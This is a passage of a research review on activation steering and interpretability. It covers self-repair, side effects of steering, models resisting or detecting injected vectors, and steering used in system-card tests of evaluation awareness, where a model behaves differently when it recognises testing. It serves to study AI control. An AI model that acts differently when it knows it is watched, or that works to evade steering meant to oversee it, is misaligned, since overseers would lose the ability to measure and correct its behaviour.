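Steering with several features together might help when a concept has split among them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the features with the best statistical scores is not optimal, and that including related split features could improve steering. Louapre, however, gained little from steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers, perhaps because the features were near-copies of one another.

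### Whether the famous demonstration overstated control

Golden Gate Claude made feature steering look more precise than it was, though anyone who used it could see that the method affected a production model. Anthropic had picked one vivid feature out of millions, and the demonstration counted as a success if the model kept mentioning the bridge. A useful intervention would have to change one behaviour without changing the model's other answers. When Anthropic tested for that, the same model showed side effects that could not have been predicted from the features' descriptions.

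In this case, the inflated expectations came from Claude, a production model, and the less favorable results from Llama and Gemma came later. Those results do not show that Claude was easier to steer than the small models, because nobody has tested Claude on AxBench or tested a random sample of its features. Feature steering does affect Llama-3.3-70B, though the model sometimes recovers partway through an answer.

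A fair comparison between model sizes would have to choose features by their effect on the output and account for how many features each model's dictionary misses. Dictionaries of the same size would probably miss more features in the largest model, and so make it look harder to steer than it is.

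## Redundancy and shared components

Even a well-chosen intervention can fail if several components can do the same job, because disabling one may barely change the output. Another problem is that a single component may do several jobs, so changing it also alters behaviours that the researcher meant to leave alone. In the most direct test of redundancy, the same amount of damage had a greater effect on larger models than on small ones, even though larger models have more components and more skills, which could plausibly make both problems worse. There is very little evidence about how component sharing changes with model size.

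### Direct and total effects

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Since the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much one attention head adds directly to the logit of the right answer, which is the head's direct effect. The head's total effect is the change in that logit when the researcher ablates the head and lets later components respond.

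Take an invented example in which a head contributes 2.0 to the logit for "Mary". If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the logit by 2.0. But later heads now contribute 1.4 more than before, so the logit falls by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect,

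which here is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, or 70% of the loss. If the other tokens' logits stay the same, a fall of 2.0 makes the odds of "Mary" about seven times lower, while a fall of 0.6 doesn't quite halve them. Someone who disabled this head to stop a behaviour would get much less than the head's direct effect suggested.

### Evidence that models repair themselves

The best-known case is GPT-2 small's backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the regular name-mover heads. The researchers who found them suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

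McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer by replacing its output with its output on unrelated prompts, then measured how the later layers changed. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the right answer after they ablated an earlier one, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which often lower the score of the model's leading answer, also lowered it less. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

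Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect by ablating single heads on ordinary text, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 7B. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it varied so much that they gave no overall percentage. Even for one head, self-repair ranged from almost none of the head's original contribution on some tokens to more than all of it on others, where ablating the head improved the prediction.

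Some of this repair comes from rescaling. Before predicting a token, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the remaining contributions end up slightly larger. If they grow by 2%, a 10-logit lead over another token grows by 0.2 logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they call the figure a rough guide.

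Backup heads may do more than fill in for ablated heads. Rushing and Nanda found that GPT-2 small's backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. The backup heads also started copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the regular name movers read. This suggests that backup heads can always copy names but usually don't because earlier heads have already done so.

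Rushing and Nanda also noticed, without testing it systematically, that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to benefit from self-repair. Disabling these heads might block a task effectively, but many other tasks depend on them too.

### Opposition in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the apparent repair comes from components that were already counteracting the ablated one, not from the model detecting damage and reacting to it, as the word "repair" suggests. When the ablated component's output falls, these components have less to counteract.

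They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. The researchers changed the signal from these neurons by degrees and measured how much each of 81 later components (neurons and similar small units) contributed to the verdict. They describe the contribution as a straight line:

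E = c + γλ.

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite verdict. The constants c and γ belong to the later component. In an invented example where c is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 in the intact model, so it slightly opposes the right verdict. With the signal removed, it contributes 0.2. An ordinary ablation study would count this increase of 0.5 as self-repair, although the component followed the same rule throughout.

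Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the same kind of line, and all seven were opponents. This is good evidence against a hidden mechanism that turns on after damage, at least for these tasks. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their outputs related to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of opponents may differ elsewhere.

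If they are right, self-repair is less of a threat to control than it seems. A researcher could measure the slope with a few mild interventions and then predict the response to a moderately stronger one. The model's weights also roughly indicate in advance which components will respond most. But the four main models are all about the same size, so they can't show whether the opposition grows with model size.

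### Self-repair from 410 million to 12 billion parameters

McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda, showed that self-repair exists in several models, but neither group established a trend with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested for a trend in six Pythia models, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Pythia suits this test because all its models learned from the same data in the same order.

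They ablated heads that copy the right name. The ten most important of these heads contribute different amounts in different models, so ablating ten heads everywhere would have been an unfair comparison. Instead, the researchers removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each model and measured how far the right name's lead over the wrong one fell. These are the results on 2,000 new sentences:

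| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in the right name's lead | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models made up for slightly more than the whole loss, and the 12-billion-parameter model for about a third. Most of the decline came between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and the two largest models made up for almost the same share, so extending the trend to 70 billion would be a mistake.

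One cause is that the heads that hold back the leading name had less effect in larger models, so less could be recovered when they eased off. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, these opposing heads lowered the name's lead by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model. The other attention heads also made up for less of the remaining loss in larger models. Their net response covered about 80% of it in the smallest model, compared with 9% in the largest.

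The backup heads still had an effect in the 12-billion-parameter model. When Gupta and colleagues stopped them from responding, the right name's lead fell by a further 0.30. The backup response was also spread across more heads. One head provided at least 90% of the positive response at 1 billion parameters, while it took 34 heads to reach that level at 12 billion. Some heads' effects may have cancelled each other out, but the researchers haven't tested this.

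Damaging the heads by rounding their weights to four bits produced a similar pattern. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. The share also rose overall in a second model family, OPT.

For this task, a test on a small model would understate how much a large model changes when a researcher removes a given contribution. Removing that contribution may still be harder in a large model. Gupta and colleagues identified 98 name-copying heads in the smallest model and 389 in the largest, although the count didn't rise steadily with model size. A large model could therefore have more heads doing the same job at once and still recover less after losing some of them.

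The evidence covers one simple task in models of up to 12 billion parameters. A possible sign of self-repair at 70 billion comes from Chinchilla, where it could account for the unexplained gap between direct and total effects.

### Layers that cancel part of the previous layer

Steering usually adds something to the residual stream, and later layers might subtract it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a possible mechanism for this in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. Through roughly the first two-thirds of these models, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

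The effect depends on the direction. Suppose someone adds a small vector Δ, and the next layer responds by adding eΔ. The stream then carries

Δ + eΔ = (1 + e)Δ.

The next layer cancels the addition completely if e is −1 and increases it by half if e is 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest directions in a layer's output often had e values near −1 or 0.5. Two steering vectors of the same length could therefore have very different effects, even in the same layer.

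Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this correction is why Anthropic had to boost features to as much as ten times their highest normal activity. They also propose steering along directions that the next layer doesn't correct. Both ideas are reasonable, but the paper doesn't test either on steering. The Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B, which has this correction, worked best at a much lower multiple, so correction doesn't always require extreme amplification.

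They report that the pattern persists across model sizes, but they don't show that it gets stronger with size. The difference between model families may matter more for early demonstrations. GPT-2, the standard small model for circuit research, doesn't have the pattern, and neither do Microsoft's Phi models. An intervention developed on GPT-2 could therefore work less well in a Llama model of any size.

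### Heads that serve two tasks

Sharing causes the opposite problem, because the intervention has an effect in too many places. Merullo and colleagues measured this sharing in GPT-2 Medium by comparing its circuits for the indirect-object task and for naming an object's colour. They kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage of the analysis, which gave 32 heads across the two circuits. Of these, 25 (78%) belonged to both. Two random sets of about the same size would share roughly two of the model's 384 heads.

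Of the other seven heads, four steer the model away from the wrong name and matter only in the indirect-object circuit. The remaining three bring information about the question to the end of the prompt and matter only in the colours circuit. Both circuits then use largely the same heads to copy the answer.

These tasks are unusually similar, since each involves choosing a word from the prompt and copying it. The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years shares essentially no heads with its indirect-object circuit. The percentage also depends on the cutoff researchers use to count a head as important, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

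Still, the result shows why a change made for one task can affect another. A head that copies whichever word it attends to will copy both names and colours. If someone edits its weights so that it copies less, the model gets worse at both tasks. Steering is more flexible, because a developer can apply the vector to only some prompts.

A head can help with one task and hurt another. The three inhibition heads are essential to the indirect-object circuit, but they slightly interfere with the colour task. When the researchers replaced these heads' activations with ones from a different prompt, the right colour's lead grew by about 1% to 3%. A developer who tested only the colour task might delete the heads as useless and then find that the model confuses names.

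Shared components can also be useful. For example, one change to Claude 3.5 Haiku's antonym features worked in several languages. Whether a developer wants such a broad effect depends on what they are trying to change.

### More specialised parts or more reuse

Large models can do more things than small ones. These extra abilities might come from additional specialised parts, which would make narrow changes easier, or from new uses of existing parts, which would make side effects worse.

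Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory that favours specialised parts. (The name has nothing to do with rounding weights.) They propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, which it either has or hasn't learned. Training picks up the most frequently useful quanta first. If we number the quanta in that order, the share of predictions that use quantum k is proportional to

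k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive constant. The error that a model with n quanta could still remove by learning more is then roughly proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters can learn ten times as many quanta. It has everything the smaller model has, plus a long list of rarer skills.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 in Pythia models. With that value, ten times as many quanta would remove only about 17% of the remaining avoidable error (10^−0.083 ≈ 0.83). Most of the added quanta would rarely matter, which sounds encouraging for control because removing a rarely used skill should affect few other predictions.

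However, a quantum is a unit of skill, and the theory doesn't cover which heads or neurons carry it out, so two quanta could share most of their components. The colour task needs three heads that the indirect-object task doesn't use, and those three feed into heads that serve both tasks. If larger models usually learn new skills in this way, they could have both more specialised parts and more reuse.

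The evidence for the theory is also much clearer in toy networks than in language models. On an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, networks learned each subtask suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency. Some of the Pythia models' predictions also improved suddenly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as several quanta contributing to the same prediction. If so, removing one quantum would make many predictions slightly worse, and clean edits would be harder to make.

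Researchers could investigate the question directly by finding the circuits for the same pairs of tasks in several sizes of one model family and comparing the overlap. Merullo and colleagues studied overlap in only one model, with about 350 million parameters.

### Side effects of steering

Side effects are easier to measure than overlap between circuits. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Nineteen change activations, and the other four are forms of prompting and fine-tuning. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed a target concept. The researchers also combined 11 measures of unwanted change, including fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests.

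Some activation methods expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting method, but all of those caused more side effects overall. Steering is therefore still useful when a developer wants a strong effect and can accept the damage. Interventions learned through training generally balanced strength and side effects better than simple differences of averages.

The comparison varies model size but shows no clear trend. For A-PSR, a trained method that adjusts the steering strength for each token, the concept score rose by 1.20 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one. The combined side-effect scores were 0.11 and 0.12, or about 0.09 per point gained in both models. Methods that steer a single layer are harder to compare across sizes because they used layer 20 in both models, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger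 one.

Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. When they reversed the vector, the improvements disappeared or turned into losses. General damage would probably lower the scores in both directions, so these results suggest that some concepts are linked inside the model, though not necessarily through shared heads.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) studied these links between safety-related behaviours. They used five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each time, they steered one kind of behaviour, such as hallucination or bias, and then tested the others. They measured the spillover as

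√[(1/n) Σᵢ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)²],

where yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the scores on the i-th untargeted test before and after steering, and n is the number of tests. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling. If two scores changed by +6 and −6 points and two others stayed the same, the average change would be zero but the spillover would be about 4.2 points.

Spillover into reasoning scores was below 2%. Social behaviours such as flattery changed much more, as did moral and political judgements. The direction of the change was often hard to predict. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Making models comply with harmful requests left Llama far more willing to agree with toxic statements but had almost no such effect on Qwen.

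Some of this spillover is avoidable. Siu and colleagues usually rejected steering vectors that changed the models' predictions too much on ordinary prompts. Without this check, spillover rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to relevant prompts also helped, except when the target was bias, probably because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary ones.

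Siu and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The methods with the best trade-offs stayed largely the same, and social behaviours were the most sensitive to harmfulness steering at every size. A small model therefore seems useful for choosing a method and deciding which side effects to look for. They warn that the size of the effects may change, so a developer would have to remeasure them on the larger model.

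### What to expect in larger models

Redundancy would make larger models harder to control if they restored more of what an intervention removes, which is called self-repair, or if they had more components doing each job. There is fairly good evidence that self-repair does not increase with size for one circuit in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but almost none for other tasks or larger models. Having more attention heads do the same job remains a plausible obstacle, particularly to disabling an ability completely, which requires finding all of them.

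Sharing components could make side effects broader or narrower, depending on how much larger models reuse them, and I don't think the current evidence favours either. The tests in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and *SteeringSafety* stop at 9 billion parameters. In the earlier comparison of Llama 3 models, steering lowered exam scores more in the larger, 70-billion-parameter model, but both models received equal steering strengths rather than equal relative doses.

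Researchers could test both predictions in one experiment by removing the same direct contribution from an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model in the same family, recording how many heads they had to ablate, and measuring performance on the target task and a wide range of others.

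## Models that notice and correct steering

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, before the model outputs its next token. A model can also undo steering over the course of a long answer, because each new token depends on the text it has already written. If steering pushes the answer off topic, the model can respond to that text by returning to the question, even while the researcher is still adding the vector.

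McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this endogenous steering resistance. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while boosting a feature for human body positions. The model began by describing how to stand and sit, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well. The new explanation contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a law of optics, so the steering still had some effect.

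### Five models and 38 questions

McKenzie and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models. They asked 38 how-to questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. In each trial, they chose a random sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the question and added its direction at one layer for every token of the answer. When features had labels, they left out the more abstract ones, because it is harder to tell when they have pushed an answer off topic.

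The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts would average about 30 out of 100. This made steering harm each model's answers by about the same amount. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt. A recovery counted as successful if the last attempt scored higher than the first.

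When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4% of its answers and recovered in 3.8%, or about 185 of 4,877. The other four models, with about 4,500 to 4,900 trials each, restarted at most 1.2% of the time and recovered in under 1% of answers. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering must have caused the restarts.

Even the largest model therefore recovered explicitly in only 4% of its steered answers. When the researchers applied the same steering strength to every feature instead of adjusting it for each one, successful recoveries peaked at 1.0%. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the model too incoherent to correct anything.

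The 3.8% excludes answers that drifted back to the question with no explicit acknowledgment. McKenzie and colleagues tried to count these with another AI judge, but did not rely on it because it gave high scores to many answers that a human rater thought had barely recovered.

They say their result is consistent with the weaker steering that Ali and colleagues found in larger Llama 2 models. But explicit recovery can't explain that earlier result, because those models were choosing between two lettered answers and couldn't restart.

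### Reacting to text and staying on topic

A model might restart because it reads its own off-topic text, or because something inside it responds to the steering vector. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B continue them. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. When steered, the same model restarted in only 2% to 3% of its answers to the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

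The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart without the model detecting the vector. The gap in restart rates may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers needed long off-topic passages, so they excluded questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early.

A second control tested what happens after the restart, while steering is still pushing the model off topic. The researchers took 447 recoveries and scored continuations under the same steering in three conditions. The steered model averaged 8.7 with no earlier text to continue, and 30.4 when it continued an ordinary on-topic passage as long as its own correction. The text it had written after correcting itself averaged 54.5.

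Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The model's own correction may be a stronger cue than ordinary text on the same subject, or the act of correcting may activate other mechanisms that counteract the steering. Selection could also contribute, because the highest-scoring text came from answers that had already recovered. I would treat the sustained resistance as real but its cause as unknown.

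The researchers also looked for features involved in restarting. They compared the model's activations on answers paired with the right questions and with the wrong ones, and found 26 features that differed. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B when they set those features to zero, and when they added a prompt telling the model to stop and return to the question if it noticed itself drifting:

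| Condition, all with steering | Restarted | Recovered successfully |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features set to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Prompt to self-monitor | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Zeroing the selected features cut restarts by 25%, while zeroing random features of similar activity did not reduce them. About half of the 26 features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, and some had labels about formatting, so the set is not a clean detector of off-topic text. On 20 new questions, zeroing all 26 reduced successful recoveries only from 12 in 239 answers to 9 in 238, which is too few recoveries to establish much.

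The prompt had a much larger effect. It made the model restart more often, but still only about half of the restarts improved the answer.

### Size, family and training

McKenzie and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effects of size, model family and training. Gemma 2 27B recovered in under 1% of answers although it is more than three times the size of Llama-3.1-8B. The two Llama models also come from different releases.

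The researchers also steered the models at different depths, 41% of the way through the layers of Llama-3.3-70B and 59% for Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the earlier layer in the larger model because it gave better results, perhaps by leaving more layers to correct the disturbance. This choice could have inflated the difference between the models. The features came from a dictionary trained on a different layer, but that probably didn't matter much, since vectors made from Wikipedia articles without any dictionary gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%.

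Training can affect recovery more than the difference between these models does. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic examples of self-correction and raised its recovery rate from 0.4% to 18.3%, higher than the 70B model's rate with the self-monitoring prompt. The whole gain came from more frequent restarts, since the share of restarts that succeeded did not rise. The researchers did not steer the model during this training. Doing so might have taught it to recover more effectively.

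McKenzie and colleagues also used steering that plainly conflicted with the user's question. A vector that makes a model less flattering may leave its answer on topic, so the model might have nothing to correct. They did not test safety-related steering. Recovery would help when an attacker adds the vector, but it would interfere with a developer's own steering.

### Steering towards a false fact

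Steering has to be strong enough to change the model's answer but weak enough to leave the model working. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) predicts that this range of strengths will narrow as models improve.

The author tested the idea on Gemma 3 models by trying to make them say that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence. At each strength, the author measured how often the answers contained "owl" and how well the model solved five simple Python problems.

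Smaller models were much easier to steer into the false answer. The larger ones became incoherent before they began to give it. On two more questions, about geography and planets, the usable range also narrowed as model size increased, but those results cover only the three smaller models.

The author tried many steering strengths but only three questions, and built each vector from one contrasting pair, far fewer than Hao and colleagues needed for reliable vectors. The author also concedes that inexperience with steering may explain some of the difficulty. The large models broke down instead of returning to the right answer, so they did not recover in McKenzie's sense.

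The author guesses that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, so a simple vector can't easily override them. This is plausible but untested. One reader replied that the experiment used the crudest form of steering and that better methods might keep working as models grow. The author agreed this was possible, but pointed out that safety would then depend on researchers continually finding them. Another reader, who was developing a weight-based method, reported no clear decline across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

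A test with more questions found a much smaller difference. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) steered models towards a plausible wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions. Across six steering strengths, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the chosen wrong answer 24.2% of the time on average, and Qwen 2.5 32B 21.2%. The difference may be larger at each model's best strength, but these averages show no collapse like the one in Gemma 3.

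### Detecting an injected concept

A model can recover by reading its own text, but some researchers have asked whether it can detect a steering vector before the vector affects its answer. Lindsey (2025) tested this on nine production Claude models at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey told each model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added vectors for 50 random words and counted a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the word. Otherwise, it could have inferred the word from what it had just written.

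At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The production models reported no injections in 100 trials without a vector. The vectors also didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

The two Opus models were the most capable in the test, but the other models' success rates did not closely follow their capability. Post-training also had a strong effect. Detection depended heavily on the hint in the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, which a steered model would not be asked in ordinary use, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the vector.

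A small model can appear to detect steering when the steering has only biased it toward answering "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that steering made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" when asked about an injected thought, but raised the score for "yes" at least as much on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The bias therefore explained the whole effect in this model, although a larger model might not have this bias.

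Results on larger open models give more evidence that models can notice steering. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and found internal signs of detection that the final layers suppress. A model's answers may therefore understate how much information about the steering its activations contain.

The measured detection rate also depends on which answers are counted. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) calculates detection rates after removing garbled and off-topic answers. This is reasonable for studying introspection, but estimating how often a steered model would report the steering requires the rate over all answers.

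### Training models to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report injected concepts. They used vectors for 500 concepts and tested the models on 121 others. Two of the families included more than one size:

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% |
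| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% |

None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none. The larger model did better in both families, but the gap in Llama 3 may not be due to size. In a separate comparison of layers, Llama 3 8B detected 88% of injections at about the same relative depth.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa expected detection to depend on how far the vector stands out from ordinary variation between prompts. They express this as a signal-to-noise ratio,

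SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

with α and v as before and Σ describing how activations normally vary. Suppose v has length 1 and points in a direction in which activations have a standard deviation of 2, independently of other directions. A strength of 1 then gives a ratio of 0.5, and a strength of 4 gives a ratio of 2. As this predicts, detection in Gemma 2 9B rose sharply with strength, from 0% at 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

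Detection also depended on the vector's direction. Gemma detected 91% of vectors made with logistic regression, which resembled the training vectors, but only 1% of those made with principal component analysis, which mostly pointed in other directions. A developer could evade this kind of detector by building the vector differently.

Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. On the 150 factual questions, all five models tested gave the chosen wrong answer more often after the training. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% in Gemma 2 9B and from 21.2% to 34.8% in Qwen 2.5 32B. One reason is that strong steering had often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

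The training also lowered Gemma's score on school mathematics from 83% to 13%, and Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%. Because of this damage, the results don't show that awareness of steering makes a model easier to steer. They do show that a model can learn to report steering without learning to counteract it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that resistance would require training models to answer correctly despite the added vector.

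### Steering in production models

System cards, in which companies report their tests of new models, provide some evidence that steering still affects much stronger models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports an experiment on suppressing internal representations of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the card, the amount of misaligned behaviour varied across six steering conditions. The Gemma 3 post predicted that this use of steering would soon fail.

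Another page of the summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes steering with emotion vectors. Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and vectors for negative emotions made them less common. The vectors clearly had an effect, but many developers would probably have expected the opposite one. The experiments also don't show whether Mythos Preview was easier or harder to steer than smaller Claude models.

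In June 2026, Anthropic planned to use steering in a product. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally described hidden safeguards against requests to help develop frontier AI models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a review of the card, recounts that these safeguards would have made Fable 5 less effective through methods that included steering vectors. After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced them within 48 hours with a visible switch to an older model.

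The criticism was about secrecy, so the withdrawal is not evidence that steering failed. The plan suggests that Anthropic expected steering to work on Fable 5, but making a model less useful is easier than correcting one behaviour and leaving the rest intact.

More recent cards provide less evidence about control. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates activations into written explanations. These explanations suggested, for example, that the model treated a simulated emotional-support conversation as a graded exercise without saying so. The card's analysis of model internals reports no steering tests.

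Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness appeared to influence a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic could estimate the effect by suppressing the awareness at several steering strengths and reporting both the changes in behaviour and the side effects.
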